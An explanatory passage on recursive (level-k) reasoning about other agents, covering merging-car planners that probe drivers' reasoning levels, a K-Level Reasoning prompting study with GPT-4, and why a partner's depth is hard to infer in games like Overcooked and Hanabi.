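Merging is closer to the game in which players must choose differently, because one driver has to go first. In *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans' Latent States* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles. A level-1 driver expects the other driver to be level 0, so it yields. A level-2 driver expects the other driver to yield, so it pushes ahead. A level-1 driver and a level-2 driver merge smoothly, but two level-1 drivers wait for each other, and two level-2 drivers may crash.

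Their planner tracks both the other driver's level, up to level 2, and precision. After every move, it multiplies the probability of each combination by how likely such a driver was to make that move, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Hedge, by contrast, uses only whether each prediction was right. The planner also rewards actions that should reveal more about the driver, within a limit on collision risk. In practice, the car nudges toward the other lane, and the planner checks whether the driver makes room.

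In simulations, this planner avoided crashes and standoffs more than 95% of the time. A version that tracked the driver without probing did too, but it took longer to merge. A planner that assumed the other driver would always give way did noticeably worse with level-2 drivers. Ten people then drove against the planners in a simulator, and both versions that tracked the driver were again safer than the one that assumed the driver would give way. The planner classified about 60% of the drivers as level 1.

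That figure agrees roughly with laboratory estimates, but "level 1" here effectively means "cautious", so a driver who yields out of politeness or fear gets the same label as one who has reasoned about the other car. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, partly address this by estimating drivers' goals and levels together from real traffic data. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) applies active estimation of a driver's state of mind to lane changes in a realistic simulator.

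### One step ahead of an opponent

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) prompt a language model to reason about its opponents to a chosen depth. At depth 1, the model chooses an action without predicting what anyone else will do. At depth 2, it first predicts what each opponent would do at depth 1 and then chooses, and so on for greater depths.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, against four opponents in a guessing game where the target was 0.8 times the average guess. Against depth-2 opponents, a depth-3 player won 60% of rounds and a depth-2 player won 52%. Against opponents with an ordinary prompt, the depth-3 player won 77% and the depth-2 player won 82%. These differences fit the usual advantage of being exactly one step ahead, but each figure comes from only ten games of ten rounds, so the drop from 82% to 77% could easily be chance. Zhang and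 colleagues leave open how a player should find out its opponents' depth.

A cooperative player has more freedom. In Ann and Ben's game, an order-1 player does equally well with a partner one step below or one step above it, so it only has to avoid partners whose order conflicts with its own.

### When behavior reveals depth

A partner's move is informative only if the predictors disagree about it. In one Overcooked game described by Mu and colleagues, the adaptive agent learned nothing in the first four steps because the two cooks weren't in each other's way. At step 5, both headed for the pot. An order-0 partner walked into the agent's path, while an order-1 partner waited, and the weights began to change. An agent that rarely has to make way for its partner may learn very little about that partner's depth, but it also has little need for that information.

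Depth is harder to identify when several moves are equally good. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, explain this with a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors in which each action beats two others. A player who chooses paper may have expected either of the two actions that paper beats, so it is harder to infer the player's reasoning from that choice than in the ordinary game. The same ambiguity probably contributed to the low scores of orders 1 and 2 in the three-action game.

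If two levels always produce the same behavior, an agent can't tell them apart, but it doesn't need to if its only goal is to coordinate. The harder case is a partner whose behavior fits two levels now but only one of them later. For example, a driver who keeps a steady speed on an open road could be at level 1 or level 2, and the difference shows only when another car needs the lane.

A label such as "order 1" can also help predict a partner's actions even when it misdescribes the partner's reasoning. In Ann and Ben's game, a player who always chooses B looks like order 1, because both repeat their choice after a collision. An adaptive agent would coordinate with this player but wrongly infer that it had reasoned at order 1. Similarly, Mu and colleagues' agent mostly classified the reinforcement learning partner in Overcooked as order 0, and sometimes as order 2. The classification shows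 only which predictors made the fewest mistakes, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that such partners lack real theory of mind.

Preferences can also be mistaken for depth of reasoning. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a low-order hunter who cares about the partner's reward can behave exactly like a high-order hunter who cares only about their own, with both chasing the stag. If the rewards change so that helping the partner lowers a hunter's own reward, the two may act differently, and an agent that has mistaken generosity for depth will predict the wrong move.

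Worse, all the predictors may be wrong. Three orders built on the same order-0 player cover only partners whose reasoning starts from roughly the same behavior. In Hanabi, no predictor taken from an off-belief hierarchy would anticipate a person's use of the finesse, and the agent would choose whichever predictor was least inaccurate. An agent trained with SyKLRBR doesn't have to identify its partner's depth, since it can use its memory of the game to adjust, but it too has practiced only with the partners in its own hierarchy.

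People learn as they play, so even a good estimate of a partner's depth can go out of date. Follow-the-Leader gives errors from every round equal weight, so after a long game it takes many new errors to change the estimate. Giving old errors less weight would make the estimate adjust faster, but it would also make it easier for a single careless move to throw the estimate off.

When both players estimate each other's depth, each is estimating something that the other keeps changing, but they can still predict each other well. *Theory of Mind* (2014) reports simulations of agents that estimate each other's sophistication in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Pairs predicted each other poorly when both agents were at the lowest order or both were at the second lowest. All other pairs predicted each other quite accurately, and agents benefited from having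 a more sophisticated partner. In a hide-and-seek game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the less sophisticated player was usually fooled.
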